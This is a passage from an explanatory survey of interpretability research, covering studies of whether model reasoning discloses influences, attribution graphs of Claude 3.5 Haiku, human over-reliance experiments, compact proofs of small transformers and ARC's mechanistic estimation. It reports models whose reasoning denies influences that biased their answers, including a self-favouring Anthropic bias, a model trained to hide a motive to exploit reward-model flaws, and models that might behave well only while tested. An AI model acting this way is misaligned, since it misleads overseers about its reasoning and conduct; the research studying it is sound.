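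Nobody can tell from a single run whether the bet changed the estimate, since an unbiased estimate may also land on the good side. Betley and colleagues therefore worked from totals. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side. About 80 runs must then be biased, since the other 20 would split evenly and add 10 to the good side. If the reasoning in 60 of the 90 denies any influence, at most 30 of the biased runs lack a denial, so at least 50 contain one. For the Claude models, this kind of calculation attributed a large share of the bias to runs with denials.

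Users of many of the closed models can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may differ from the original. Betley and colleagues also examined the full reasoning text for Claude Opus 4.8 and found it less faithful than the summaries. They found almost no acknowledgment in the full text that the bet had an effect.

In a more realistic test, models estimated the probability that an AI investment bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower estimates when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user named another AI company. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had changed the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias. These results are not a fair comparison of the companies, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude, and a model with no preference between two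 outcomes has no bias to disclose.

All these experiments measure whether the text mentions an influence researchers already know about. They can show that written reasoning leaves things out or misstates them. High disclosure rates, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's, are encouraging, but they don't show that the rest of the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

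Researchers can look at a model's internal activity, instead of its words, to find out what it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Since single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the neurons using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features were active and how those features influenced each other and the output.

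When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One made a rough estimate, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

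The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and the part about the last digit is roughly right. But in the graph, a rough estimate of the total replaces carrying. The researchers also traced the answer within this longer exchange and found that the same features were involved.

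Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model developed its internal routes for addition by training on sums, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in the training text.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in the original model. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in some unexpected places, including a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When they swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implied. In another test, the model gave "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing its Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

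The method also revealed a motive that researchers had trained a version of the model to keep secret. The motive was to exploit known flaws in the programs that score its answers. One flaw was that the programs supposedly gave higher scores to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

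### What the attribution graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

One reason is that the replacement model imitates the original only loosely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured this on a smaller, 18-layer model. Their largest replacement chose the same next word-piece as the original for 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

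When researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms for the difference between the replacement model and the original. The outputs match exactly only because of these terms, which nobody can interpret, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way. The graphs also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Anthropic researchers have since begun to trace attention, which let them confirm some of their earlier guesses, but much about attention remains unexplained.

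The graphs are also too big to read in full. With the default settings, researchers remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which people then group and label by hand.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could fully understand a model this large. For now, Lindsey and colleagues consider the gaps "still unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful AI systems are aligned and controllable. The interventions are good evidence that the reported mechanisms are real, but they can't show how much the graphs missed.

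### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation could match a model closely and still not help someone decide whether to trust the model. The main danger is over-reliance, or accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Most evaluations of attribution methods don't involve people, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that trials with experts doing their real jobs remain rare. Most of the evidence on how explanations affect people comes from online volunteers doing short tasks.

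In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people predicted apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a simple formula with few features were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

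The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported experiments on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants, including judging whether reviews were positive and answering law-school admission questions. People did better with AI advice than without it, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

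An increase in trust can look like an improvement in judgement. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. That person gets 74 questions right, 64 by accepting right answers and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations raise the acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, the score rises to 72 + 8 = 80. But the person now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, and could have scored 80 by accepting every answer. A trial therefore needs to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

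Fluent explanations from language models can also mislead people. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People who read the explanations were faster than those who used the search engine and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanations even when the explanations were wrong.

The largest relevant meta-analysis, which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in 2024, combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The analysis measured overall performance, so it doesn't settle how often explanations help people reject wrong advice. It also covers only experiments published up to mid-2023, which mostly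 used much weaker systems than today's.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Over-reliance may be partly a reasonable way to save effort. If checking a usually correct answer takes ten minutes, many people will accept it unchecked, and an explanation that takes another five minutes to study won't change that. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its suggested route.

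In easy mazes, the explanations made little difference to over-reliance, since people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, a highlighted route reduced over-reliance, because checking whether the route crosses a wall is much easier than finding a way out. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a right answer.

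Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that letting people verify the AI's answer is the main way explanations help them make better decisions than either they or the AI would make alone. Most of the explanations that researchers had tested don't allow this. A saliency map on an X-ray can show a doctor where the network found signs of a tumour, but the doctor must still decide whether there is one. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim is more useful, because the reader can compare the two.

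An explanation of this kind helps people check the output, so it doesn't have to be faithful to how the model produced it. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a way out even if the program found it by luck. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition is a false description of what the model did, but anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 36 + 59 = 95. The two-route explanation, which combines an estimate of "near 92" with a last digit of 5, is closer to what the model did but would be a less convincing reason to believe the answer.

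The faithfulness of an explanation matters most when users can't easily check the answer themselves. A forecast about an AI bubble, for example, has no highlighted route to follow, so the user may want to know about any bias behind it.

Changing how people receive advice can also reduce over-reliance on AI. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried measures such as making participants decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. These worked better than ordinary explanations, though participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

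### From tested cases to untested ones

Even an explanation that passes its tests may be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that reverse-engineered the same kind of network on the same task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. The paper therefore distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data used to build it from how well it predicts new data. Success on new data is more convincing, because an explanation with enough adjustable details can fit almost any data it was built from.

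Testing on new data still gives only a statistical guarantee, which doesn't cover prompts from a different source. Even a small change of source can affect the results. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, disclosure became less common in all 15 models when the same words were moved from the user's message to a tool's output. Covering inputs that nobody has tried would require turning the explanation into a proof.

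## Proofs built from reverse-engineered networks

A general-purpose solver does not use the method a network has learned, so it may spend most of its time on cases that the method makes irrelevant. A proof based on a reverse-engineered explanation of the network could skip those cases. When researchers tried this on small transformers in 2024, the proofs were far shorter but certified much lower accuracy.

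### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer, containing only a single attention head, and started from different random weights. The researchers could test all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could compare the accuracy each proof certified with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

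The networks work in two steps, much like the sorting network described earlier. First, the attention head gives each number a score that rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Attention depends exponentially on this score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list [12, 50, 7, 48], 50 gets about 92% of the attention and 48 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so it outputs 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists.

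Two other parts of the network hardly matter. One makes attention depend slightly on a number's position in the list, and the other sends the last number straight to the output without using attention. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Replacing the unexplained parts with the worst case

So far this is an ordinary explanation, supported by measurements. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a number from the weights of any network of this design, and proved for each program that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof for one network consists of that theorem and a record of running the program on the network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of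 arithmetic operations in the run.

If the program returns 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of the 16.8 million lists. This is a formal guarantee that doesn't rely on sampling. The program counts lists on which the network must be right, so it also identifies those lists.

The programs handle the unexplained parts of the network by pessimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with whichever possible value would do the most harm, rather than with zero or an average. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the unexplained part could change that lead by anything from −2 to +3. The program assumes −2, which still leaves the right answer 3 points ahead, so the network must be right whatever the unexplained part does. If the range went down to −6, the program would have to count the list as an error, even if the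 real value was never below −1.

### How understanding shortens the proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every list and requires no understanding of how the network works. The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the program has confirmed that the network outputs 50 for [12, 50, 12, 48], for [7, 50, 7, 48] and for a few similar lists. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must then also give the correct output for the mixed list [12, 50, 7, 48]. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. The proof treats the last number separately because the network produces its output at that position.

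Since position has little effect, the program uses the worst case for position instead of checking each possible order. This reduces the number of cases from 16.8 million to about 180,000. Each case also takes less computation, because the program multiplies out the weight matrices once and reuses the results.

The sub-cubic proofs work with only two values at a time, using the finding that attention rises steeply with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last. In one of the networks, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. A different number in the list can raise a wrong answer by about 43 points if it gets as much attention as the largest number. If it is one step smaller, it gets about a third of that attention and can still add around 13 points, enough to cause an error. If it is three steps smaller, it can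 add only about 1.1. The program can therefore assume the most harmful small numbers without checking which ones are in the list. However, it does not certify lists whose top two values are too close, which make up about 6.9% of the total for this network.

Considering the parts of a network separately can also lose information about how they fit together. Suppose one part adds the last number to a wrong answer's score and another subtracts it, so the two cancel out. If the program takes the worst case for each part separately, it uses 63 as the last number for the first part and 0 for the second, which adds 63 points that can never occur. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other, leaving only the variation around that average to bound separately. This raised the accuracy that their basic sub-cubic proof certified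 from 34.9% to 70.2%.

They tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows five of these strategies, with results averaged over the 151 networks. The last column estimates how many separate numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if they took the explanation's structure for granted.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
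| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2<sup>22</sup> (4 million) | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a faster bound on the remaining error | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof makes the strongest case for the method. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof reduces the number of operations by a further factor of 16 but loses another 25 points.

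The last two proofs use a more detailed explanation of attention but save no computation overall. Their programs still have to multiply out the matrices for the copying step in full, because the researchers couldn't find a way to check that step with less computation. They knew that the network copied numbers, but not how its weights pass 64 different numbers through an internal space with only 32 dimensions. Knowing what a component does may therefore not be enough to shorten a proof.

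### Why more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds

The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network might attend to. If the explanation were exactly right, every row would be the same, because only the size of the attended number would matter. The real tables come close. On average, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, measured by singular value decomposition.

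This ratio varied between networks, so the researchers could compare networks using the same proof strategy, and therefore the same proof length. Certified accuracy tended to be higher where the main pattern was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio went with an increase of about two percentage points in certified accuracy as a share of true accuracy. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

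Pessimal ablation explains the trend. The program keeps the main pattern and uses the worst case for everything else, so the bound is tighter when less lies outside the pattern. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation. An ordinary ablation test may miss an error in the explanation if the replacement value happens to be harmless, whereas pessimal ablation allows for the most harmful value. But a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong, since the bound may be loose for other reasons.

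### How small errors become a useless bound

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors grow as they pass through a network, even when the real errors don't. Suppose an approximation leaves an error of 0.01, positive or negative, in each of 100 numbers. The next layer has 100 units, and each multiplies all the numbers by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the new error is typically about 0.1 × 0.01 × √100 = 0.01, the same as before. If all the errors push in the same direction, it is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1. More layers of the same kind widen the gap:

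| Layers | Typical error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 |

An error of 0.01 is too small to matter when the right answer leads by 5 points, but after three layers the bound on the error is so loose that the proof fails. It assumes that errors combine in the most harmful way for every unit in every layer, whereas errors that add up in one unit usually cancel in another. Multiplying the layers together would show this, but the short proof was supposed to avoid that calculation. If the layers contained ReLUs, they couldn't be multiplied together anyway.

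Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error. The errors are structureless in that nobody can find a pattern in them, and without a pattern there may be no short argument that they cancel.

The problem appeared even in a network with one layer, because its attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix and tried to bound how much the remainders could change the difference between two attention scores. The table shows the results for one network, using scores from before the network scales them down. These scores rise by about 7 for each step up in a number's size, and the last column converts the errors into steps.

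| Method | Largest error allowed for | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers together (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then assume the worst | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound each matrix by its strongest pattern | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Bound each matrix by the overall size of its entries | 2,732 | 400 |

With an error bound of 97, the program can't rule out that the network gives more attention to 36 than to 50. It can certify a list only if the largest number exceeds the others by at least 14, and only about 40% of lists meet that condition. This is why the faster bound lowered certified accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6% in the earlier table. A bound of 2,732 is useless because the numbers never differ by more than 63.

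The leftovers were not quite random either. When the researchers replaced the leftovers' entries with random values of similar size, the largest error was typically about 1.31, compared with the real 1.85. Anyone who assumed the leftovers were random would have underestimated the largest error by nearly a third.

### Modular addition

The networks in the first study had no ordinary neurons, which make up much of a language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) extended the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. Its task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers had studied such networks for years and knew the neurons' inputs and outputs, but had treated the neurons themselves as a black box.

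The network represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face with 59 hours. It averages the two positions, which gives a direction halfway between them. This angle, *u*, is half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double it. Let *v* be the angle of a possible answer. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate this integral:

∫ max(0, cos(*u* + φ)) · cos(*v* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2*u* − *v*)

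where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *v* = 2*u*, which is the right answer. An integral is the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to it. The neuron's input weights determine where on the circle the rectangle stands, and its output weights determine the rectangle's width. The network does this with several versions of the clock face at once, in which each hour covers a different angle, and adds the results.

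This explanation leads to an error bound that is quick to compute. On the part of the curve that the bound covers, the slope never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each thin rectangle. The program adds up the largest possible gap for each rectangle in a single pass through the neurons. The total covers every pair of inputs and every possible answer.

For the four clock faces in the network they studied most closely, the certified error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is again loose because it assumes that all the gaps add up, when rectangles that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low.

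Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151, every neuron took its input from and sent its output to the same clock face, as the explanation requires. They calculated bounds for these 100, and in the 82% of cases where the actual errors were small, the median certified error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

Yip and colleagues certified that the neurons roughly compute the integral. This does not guarantee that the network adds correctly, because an error of 48% could easily make a wrong answer score above the right one. The evidence for the network's accuracy is a brute-force test of all 3,481 pairs of inputs, which it passed without a mistake.

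The integral was also an incomplete explanation. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock face, their average lies near the centre and has almost no direction. The formula then predicts that the network can barely distinguish the answers, but it does much better. A formula without this weakness accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 86% for the one based on the integral. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker signals in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which help most where the main signal fails. A proof about one part of a mechanism can therefore be valid even when another part is also important to the network's performance.

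### Choosing between rival explanations

Proofs of this kind can also help settle disagreements about how a network works. The two conflicting explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe concern networks trained on group operations, such as finding the single shuffle of a set of cards that has the same effect as two given shuffles done in a row.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues developed a fuller explanation that drew on both, and turned it into a proof about the networks' accuracy. Such a proof is a harder test of an explanation than the usual experiments. If an explanation gets the mechanism wrong or leaves out something important, the program has to assume the worst case for much of the network, and the bound becomes very loose. Two incompatible explanations might both predict a network's behaviour well on the inputs researchers try, but they are unlikely to both lead to short proofs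 with tight bounds.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

These proofs all depended on people working out a mechanism by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search for a circuit and uses a general-purpose solver to check it. It gives the solver the full network and a copy in which only the circuit is active, both receiving the same input. The solver then tries to prove that

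|circuit(*x*) − network(*x*)| ≤ δ

for every input *x* in a region, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Here δ is the largest difference between the outputs that the researcher is willing to accept. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver can still prove the inequality.

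The experiments used four small image networks from the solver literature. In the network for handwritten digits, the components were single neurons. The other three networks were divided into filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a test that needed less computation because it checked the inequality only on sampled inputs. They tested whether the resulting circuits stayed within the limit across the whole region. Each row of the table averages 100 circuits.

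| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

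The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average, but on every dataset more than half of its circuits failed. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. These failures are direct evidence that a circuit can look faithful on the inputs researchers test but stop matching the network on nearly identical ones.

A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. A circuit may work when researchers set these components to zero but fail when they set them to their average values. The solver can prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every combination of values those components could take across a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test. Finding a circuit that was certain to pass took 3 to 90 minutes.

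The third guarantee is that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Testing components one at a time can fail to establish this. Suppose one component of a circuit produces the right answer, another adds 5 and a third subtracts 5. Removing any one of them gives the wrong output, but removing the last two together changes nothing. The paper proves that such cases can't occur if the solver certifies both of the other guarantees together and the regions satisfy certain conditions. Adding components to a valid circuit then never breaks it, so trying to remove each component once leaves a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist.

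All three guarantees are about the circuit and its relation to the network, not the network's accuracy. If the network misclassifies a 7 as a 1, a certified circuit will reproduce the error. The circuit is also only a list of neurons or filters, and someone still has to work out what they do.

In principle, a certified circuit could help verify the network. If the circuit's and network's scores never differ by more than δ and the circuit's top score leads by more than 2δ, both must give the same label, so a proof about the circuit would also apply to the network. But to certify the circuit, the solver has to handle it and the full network together, which is probably harder than verifying the network directly. Certification therefore uses a computationally demanding proof to make an explanation more trustworthy, whereas Gross and colleagues used an explanation to reduce the computation a proof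 needed.

### Prospects for larger networks

Every network in these experiments is tiny compared with a language model, and the GPT-2-scale certificates mentioned earlier don't cover accuracy. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but said nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and so add more noise.

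The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. They suggest several remedies for compounding errors. One is to fine-tune a network until it matches its explanation more closely, which would reduce the mismatch that a worst-case bound must allow for. The proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network and not the original, which may be good enough for a developer who can choose which version to release.

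The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first study, is more pessimistic. It considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", because a proof has to allow for every way the network's parts could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that these interactions are harmless often means proving that a pattern is absent, which can be extremely hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no sign of a pattern that would make it false. ARC therefore gives up the worst-case guarantee and works on estimates that assume there is no pattern until someone finds one.

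## Estimating a network's behaviour from its structure

ARC's alternative to proof is the mechanistic estimate, a figure for how a network behaves, deduced from its weights without assuming that test runs are representative. The method treats small errors as unrelated until someone finds a pattern in them. This means it can work for some networks where proofs are hopeless, but the estimate can be badly wrong if a pattern goes unnoticed.

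### Competing with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is *p*, the standard error after *N* samples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a network with 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.02 points takes a million samples. Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and requires no understanding of the network's internals.

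ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Michael Winer of ARC gives a working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is that an estimator should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen looks like behaviour it has. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allows about a million combinations, and a rough analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0. If someone runs the network on 100 combinations and gets 1 every time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. Under ARC's rule, the estimator counts the 100 known cases and keeps its prediction of 0 for the others, which gives an average of about 0.0001.

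ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) defends this seemingly perverse strictness by arguing that if the network really does output 1 every time, there is a short explanation for it, and the estimator should have that explanation before it answers 1. The strictness is meant for models that might behave well only because they have detected that they are being tested.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for every network design, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than the weights. It may use about as much computation as *N* runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be no larger than *V*/*N*, the error of an average over *N* samples, where *V* is the variance of the network's output.

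As the conjecture stands, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC splits the input into a randomly chosen context and a remainder. The estimator must give the network's average output for the chosen context, and its error is averaged over contexts. A short explanation cannot hold all those answers, so it has to describe something about how the network works. In a more practical version of the conjecture, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, in roughly the same time as the training.

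Nobody can strictly prove or refute the general principle, because "mechanistic" is undefined. Floridi's reference to "sufficiently expressive" systems has the same weakness. But anyone can test the principle on a particular type of network by giving both methods the same amount of computation and comparing their errors.

### Failures too rare to sample

ARC wants such estimators mainly for failures that testing would never reveal. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating that probability by sampling disasters directly would take around 10<sup>18</sup> runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total. The answer depends heavily on independence, though. If the three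 conditions always occurred together, the probability of disaster would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when a model's circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show the model newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. An estimator could instead find, say, three neurons that each check for a different sign of 2032, and work out from the weights that the model would behave badly if all three were active, without anyone having to write an input that activates them.

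Early experiments did not favour this approach. Hilton describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, where the "disaster" was the model picking a particular unlikely word-piece as its top choice for the next one. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the bias. The method based on internal activity used only the network's last layer, so this was a weak test of what a full analysis could do.

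### AlgZoo's ten-parameter network

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, so few that it ought to be possible to understand them completely. ARC has mostly studied the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

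The smallest network takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights. ARC worked out by hand a version that is always right. After the network has read both numbers, one neuron holds max(0, *y* − *x*) and the other holds max(0, *x* − *y*). Whichever is above zero shows which number is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two output scores is *ax* − *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive and depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the point (*x*, *y*) falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line *x* = *y*, so *a* and *b* would have to be equal there for a perfect score, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

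The network therefore makes mistakes only in the thin wedges between the lines *x* = *y* and *ax* = *by*. The test inputs come from a bell curve, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is the fraction of a full circle that the wedges cover. That is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

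### Surprise accounting

ARC also uses this network to show what it means by full understanding. Surprise accounting measures coincidences in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup> counts as *b* bits. Ten heads in a row, for example, is 10 bits. The total for an explanation includes every coincidence that it had to check, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy afterwards. For the ten-parameter network, nearly nothing is left over, so the total comes from the checks:

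| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training selects one network from many possible ones, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the explanation's total is no higher than the amount of selection, because training then accounts for all the coincidences. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match here, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but ARC did not measure the selection.

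The test excludes explanations that just check every case. If a network had a million regions and someone confirmed each one separately, the total could be a million bits. Training can't have done more selection than the weights can hold, and 432 weights of 32 bits each hold fewer than 14,000 bits. Checking every region might prove that the network is accurate, but it would treat the network's success as a long run of luck.

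### Where understanding runs out

The next network ARC studied closely has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region. Its estimates are roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

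The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more help to compute "leave-one-out" maximums, the largest number when one position is ignored. These are useful for the task because, in a list such as [3, 9, 7], ignoring the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, which shows that 9 is the largest number and 7 is the second-largest.

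ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums with 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate. But knowing a good way to do the task did not explain how the trained network does it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and the descriptions of the first five are approximations whose errors nobody has accounted for. ARC could not use what it knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

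It has challenged others to do so. A successful method must match sampling using the same amount of computation, on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that one lucky guess doesn't count. Several readers have since described more of the mechanism. One found a formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons. Another noticed that the network reaches 100% accuracy if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. These findings come largely from watching the network run, and neither reader produced an accuracy estimate that matches sampling.

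### Progress on random networks

ARC has had more success with much bigger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) with random weights. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

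The average output of a single neuron is a textbook calculation. If its input *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, *x*) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are slightly correlated. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means, variances and covariances, followed by measures of departure from a bell curve. Their program calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before and drops any above a chosen order, *K*.

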